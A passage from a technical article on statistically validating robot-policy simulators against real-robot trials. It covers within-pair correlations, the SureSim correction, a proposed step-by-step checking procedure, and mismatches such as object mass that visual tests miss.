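Hickok's published counts show how far apart the two correlations can be. Across his five policies, simulated and real success rates have a Pearson correlation of 0.90, which would make 45 real trials worth 237 if it were the right number to use. Trial by trial, 69 rollouts succeeded in both settings, 57 only in simulation, 10 only on the robot and 89 in neither. The correlation over these 225 pairs is 0.46, and part of that comes from some policies being better than others. Once each policy's own averages are subtracted, it is 0.38. The 45 real trials of a typical policy are therefore worth about

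45 / (1 − 0.38²) = 53.

With w = 1, they would be worth only about 34. His simulator helps rank policies but adds almost no precision to the estimate of any one policy's success rate.

Luo and colleagues found that, for self-driving cars at intersections, simulated and real distances to the nearest vehicle matched so closely that 138 pairs and 781 extra simulated events gave as precise an estimate as 807 real events. For a four-legged robot's speed errors, however, the correlation was 0.07, and simulation reduced the variance of the estimate by only 0.3%. Learning a better prediction from 50 of the 200 pairs raised the correlation to 0.62, but those pairs could no longer be used for the estimate, and the variance fell by only about 6%. The SureSim team found that, with few pairs, intervals based on this weighting can miss the true value more often than stated.

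The SureSim correction looks better in an independent test than these numbers would suggest. In *Beyond Binary Success* (not the Snyder paper with the same main title), Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had π0.5 grasp a letter-shaped block in 300 real trials, and it succeeded in 65%. They then drew three separate sets of 20 pairs of real and simulated trials. The real trials alone gave estimates of 75%, 55% and 75%, while the corrected estimates, which used 1,000 more simulated trials, were 70%, 66% and 71%. For π0, the largest error fell from 5.3 to 3.3 points. Reducing the spread as much as the correction did for π0.5 would normally require a correlation of about 0.97 between the real and simulated results within pairs. Three sets are too few to measure spread well, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

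### A procedure for checking a simulator

The following procedure is a proposal based on the evidence so far. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Match the severity by measurement.** Record camera shifts in centimetres and degrees, and lighting by the brightness and colour of the images the policy receives. Where a match is impossible, test several sizes in both settings.
2. **Check the baseline.** Run the unchanged scene in both settings. If the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds in either one, change the task before ranking anything. Light fine-tuning in the simulator may help if only the simulated rate is low.
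3. **Rank the factors in simulation,** and treat those that the trials can't separate as tied.
4. **Run a small real test.** Take one factor from the top of the simulated order, one from the middle and one from the bottom, plus the unchanged scene, all from the same starting positions. Write down beforehand what would count as failure, such as a loss of more than 20 points from the bottom factor.
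5. **Calculate the correlation within pairs** for each condition. If it is below about 0.5, more real trials will probably help more than more simulated ones.
6. **Repeat the real test** when the policy family, camera or simulator changes. Each of these has changed a factor's effect or its rank in the studies above.

With 40 rollouts per condition, step 4 takes 160 rollouts, or about three hours at *RoboDojo*'s pace plus the time to change the scene. A test of this size can reliably separate two factors only if their drops differ by at least about 30 points.

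The small test is therefore better at exposing a bad simulator than confirming a good one, since three factors can easily fall into the right order by luck. If five factors look harmless in simulation but one is very harmful in reality, testing one of the five at random has a one in five chance of finding it. A team that plans to skip real tests for the whole bottom group should first test several factors from it on the real robot.

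### Factors that nobody listed

All this validates a simulator only for the factors in the test. A simulator that matches reality on lamps, tablecloths and camera positions may still be wrong about a greasy gripper or a worn hinge. In Hickok's experiment, for example, the real plastic bin was much lighter than its simulated copy, so the robot easily pushed it out of place. Tests of lighting or camera pose would not have revealed this mismatch, which largely explains the policies' low real success on the bin tasks.

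A team can at least measure how far agreement between simulation and the real robot extends by writing down the simulated prediction before testing each new factor on the robot, then counting how often the predictions hold. Correct predictions for several visual factors would be some evidence about the next visual factor, but very little about friction or mass.

Simulation can also suggest failures that weren't on the list. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a search inside the Veo video model found unsafe behaviours that the Gemini Robotics team then reproduced on the real robot. Such a search can only find failures that the model can generate.

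The better protection is to draw some real trials at random from ordinary use, without choosing a factor to vary. Anything that varies in ordinary use can then affect the real results, and SureSim's correction includes its harm even if the simulator leaves it out. This lowers the correlation between simulated and real results and widens the interval. The draw has to be random, but Luo and colleagues point out that teams tend to collect the interesting cases instead. Even a random draw can miss rare problems. If 30 randomly chosen work sessions pass without a new kind of failure, one that affects more than a tenth of sessions is unlikely, but one that affects a fiftieth would go unseen more than half the time.
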